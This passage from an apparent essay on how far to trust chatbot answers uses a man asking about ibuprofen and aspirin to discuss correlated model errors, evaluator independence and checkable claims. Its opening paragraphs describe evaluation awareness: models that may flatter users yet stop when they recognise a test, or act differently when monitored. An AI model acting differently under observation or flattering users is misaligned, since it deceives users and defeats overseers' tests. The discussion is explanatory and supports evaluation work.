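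Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites evaluation awareness as one reason outsiders should not limit their testing to the finished model shortly before release.

Evaluators have responded by trying to observe models outside obvious tests. Under an agreement with OpenAI, a team from Apollo Research will study models during training and while OpenAI's staff use them, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning that precedes such behaviour. This should make it easier to find differences between how models behave in tests and in ordinary use, though a model might also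 behave differently when it recognises that someone is monitoring its ordinary work.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a bigger problem for tests of sincerity and conduct than for tests of factual knowledge. A model that doesn't know about a drug interaction can't improve its answer by recognising the test, so evaluation awareness is a weak reason to doubt a good score on pharmacology. It is a stronger reason to doubt a perfect score for honesty, because a model that flatters users could stop doing so when it recognises a test.

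### What agreement between models adds

The man could also ask a second chatbot. Suppose each is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. Both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 98.8% of the time (0.81/0.82). But if they make exactly the same errors, they always agree, and their shared answer is still right only 90% of the time.

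Most pairs of models fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, then the chance that two agreeing models are right is

(0.81 + 0.09ρ) / (0.82 + 0.18ρ)

Among 15 models, Chen measured an average correlation of 0.46 on a mix of easier questions and 0.38 on a harder set. With these values, the formula gives a 94.3% and 95.0% probability, respectively, that the statement is true. The second chatbot therefore roughly halves the man's risk of believing something false, from 10% to between 5% and 6%. If the chatbots' errors were independent, the risk would have fallen to 1.2%.

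Chen's questions mostly had more than two possible answers, so these percentages are only a rough guide. When a question has many wrong answers, two wrong models can give different ones, which makes agreement better evidence. But wrong models tend to give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

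Models share errors partly because they learn from much of the same text, where a popular misconception may appear thousands of times. Some also have more in common than users know. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although no public statement linked the two. They also found that more accurate models had more highly correlated errors, so models' agreement doesn't become more independent as they improve. This may be because better models make fewer random mistakes, and the errors that remain come from their sources.

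A majority vote among many models can do worse than one good model. On the questions about Colombian law, a vote among 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't show which model to believe.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much independent information a panel of models contains. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

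k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. If the correlation stayed the same, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 items, though independent errors would have led to fewer than one such case. Someone who saw nine out of nine models agree would have been much too confident about those 51.

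Choosing a second model from a different company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculated how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the answer is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In one comparison, based on judgements read from the models' internal activations, pairs of models from different families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 versus 0.36). But they accepted the same false claims almost as often (8.9% versus 9.8%). With a different method of reading the activations, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

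The formula shows why accuracy can matter more than low correlation. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept about 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Replacing one of them with a model that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%, even with the correlation still at 0.36. So for a second opinion, the man should prefer an accurate model to one whose errors are merely less correlated with the first model's.

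Researchers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues presented models with pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. Two models that accept both claims must share an error. But if both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, this test can't distinguish them from two models that are right. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions in the text answers revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. The man can try something similar by asking in one conversation whether ibuprofen interferes with aspirin, and in another whether the two are safe together. A contradiction would be a good reason to distrust the chatbot, but consistent answers would be a much weaker reason to trust it.

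Disagreement between two equally good models is more informative than agreement. If both are right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and they contradict each other, each has only a 50% chance of being right, whatever the correlation between their errors. The second chatbot is most useful for showing the man that he needs a better source. A pharmacist is a good choice if she looks up the interaction without asking the same chatbot, because her mistakes then probably have different causes.

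### Test reports are testimony too

The man hasn't run any of these tests himself. He believes the results because the testers report them, so he has to ask the same questions about the testers that he asked about the chatbot. Suppose they report that the chatbot is 99% accurate, but he thinks there is a 10% chance that the test was unsound and the true figure is 80%. His confidence in the chatbot's next answer should then be 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 97%.

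Honest testers can make large mistakes. Chen first used a grading program that misread long answers, which changed the measured accuracy of one model, Llama-4-Maverick, by 26 percentage points. Chen found the fault, regraded all the answers and reported the problem. Using a model as the grader introduces another kind of error. Kim and colleagues found that such a grader overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

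Testers can also mislead by leaving out results. A model with an error rate of 5% has only about a 5% chance of answering 60 questions without a mistake. But if a developer tests 20 equally unreliable versions, there is a 61% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. Someone who hears only about that version will think it much more reliable than it is. So it matters who decides which results become public, and Hume's advice to be careful with interested witnesses applies to any company that tests its own product.

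Outside evaluators have less to gain from a good result, but they depend on the company for access. In September 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic didn't pay for the work. METR had ten business days to use the model and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

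The following month, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's argument that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. The review relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, which is reassuring about what the review contains. But a right of veto weakens the evidence from published reviews as a group, because readers would never see one that the company had blocked.

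Anthropic gave METR much more internal information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and explain how far its findings depended on the missing material. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied that they protected commercial secrets and accepted that they made METR's work hard for others to verify.

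In Nyāya terms, a reliable speaker must both know the matter and convey it. A company can give an evaluator more access, which helps it to know the matter, while restricting what it can convey. Because the assessment is redacted, readers can examine less of METR's evidence and have to rely more on its judgement. METR sometimes publishes conclusions its host may not welcome, which is one sign that its judgement is independent. In a review of Anthropic's claims about automated research (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks had been low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

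OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but thinks the access falls short of the promise.

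Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that good evaluators aren't enough if everyone else has to accept their judgement without seeing the evidence. She points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the published tests. Her objection is strong where experts interpret the same evidence differently. It matters less for a test of drug facts, because readers who can see the questions, answers and grades can judge for themselves whether the testers were right.

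None of these assessments measures how often a chatbot is right about ibuprofen. But the man can ask the same questions about a test that does: whether the testers used the product he uses, whether the developer could edit or block the report, and whether the testers published every result.

### Claims that carry their own check

A hearer can verify some claims without knowing the source's record. If a chatbot says that 8,051 is not a prime number because it equals 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to confirm this, even if the chatbot is wrong about everything else.

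A computer-checked proof works the same way on a larger scale. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. If a model writes a thousand bad proofs and one good one, the checker rejects the bad ones. The model's error rate therefore hardly matters, and even a randomly generated proof would do if it passed.

The reader still has to trust that the checking program works, though many people can test it and use it on other proofs. The formal statement also has to match the claim in ordinary language, so someone who understands both has to compare them. For example, a proof might cover only numbers above 100, while the model's summary covers all numbers. The checker would accept the proof, but the summary could still be false.

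Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes relying on a dependable source from understanding the reasons for a claim oneself, and worries that people will stop trying to understand because models make relying on them so easy. The factors of 8,051 show a reader why it is not prime. With a long computer-checked proof, a reader may know that every step is valid without understanding why the theorem is true. The reader then trusts the proof checker instead of the model. The checker is much more reliable, so this is a great improvement if the reader only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

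Most claims can come with only part of what a reader needs to check them. A program can come with tests, but they cover only the cases someone thought of. A quotation can come with a link, which lets the reader confirm the wording but not whether it is true. Marchal and colleagues make falsifiability one of their conditions for trusting AI systems, alongside competence. This is sensible because an answer that includes the dose, the timing and a source gives the man several ways to find out if it is wrong. But a chatbot's answer cannot include the platelet test itself, and if he follows a link to the FDA's paper, he is then relying on the FDA rather than the chatbot.

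### Two decisions about ibuprofen

How much evidence the man needs depends on what he is going to do. Suppose the chatbot warns him that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of his aspirin, and he decides not to take any ibuprofen until he has spoken to a pharmacist. If the warning is false, he has put up with a sore knee for an evening. Now suppose it tells him he can take both every day at any time, and he does so for months. If this is false, he may lose some of his protection against another heart attack without noticing.

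Let the relief from ibuprofen be worth 1 to him, and let the harm from a real interaction be h on the same scale. He should follow a warning when its probability of being true is more than 1/(1 + h), and a reassurance when its probability is more than h/(1 + h). If h is 200, he should follow a warning that is more than about 0.5% likely to be true, but a reassurance only if it is more than about 99.5% likely to be true.

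He can't tell from overall accuracy whether an answer meets either standard. Suppose the chatbot is tested on 1,000 pairs of drugs, of which 50 interact. It identifies 40 of these, misses 10, and wrongly warns about 10 harmless pairs. It is right 98% of the time, but only 80% of its warnings are true (40 of 50), compared with 98.9% of its reassurances (940 of 950). He should follow a warning but not a reassurance, even though the reassurance is more likely to be true. Jayanta similarly asked for confirmation before costly sacrifices but not before an ordinary dose of medicine.

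The stakes depend on the decision a person bases on a statement. If the man stopped taking his aspirin because of the same warning, a mistake could be very dangerous, so he would need his doctor's advice first.

| Evidence | Waiting before taking ibuprofen | Taking both drugs every day |
|---|---|---|
| Record on similar claims | Reasonable accuracy on common medicines | Accuracy of its reassurances about drug interactions, and the share of real interactions it misses |
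| Size of the test | A few dozen checked answers | About 600 checked reassurances without an error, to rule out an error rate above 0.5% |
| Hidden conditions | No particular reason to think that this question is unusual | The same version and settings as in the test, and questions that mention doses, timing and type of aspirin |
| Agreement | Not needed | A source with different errors, such as a pharmacist who looks up the interaction |
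| Testers | A published result with no obvious fault | Independent testers who publish their methods and all their results |
| Check on the claim itself | Not needed | The FDA's advice on timing, and a doctor who knows his history |

He may never find a test that meets the requirements in the last column, since few benchmarks contain 600 questions on so narrow a topic. But a pharmacist and his doctor can answer his question without one. For the daily tablets, the chatbot's answer is most useful for helping him decide what to ask the pharmacist and doctor.
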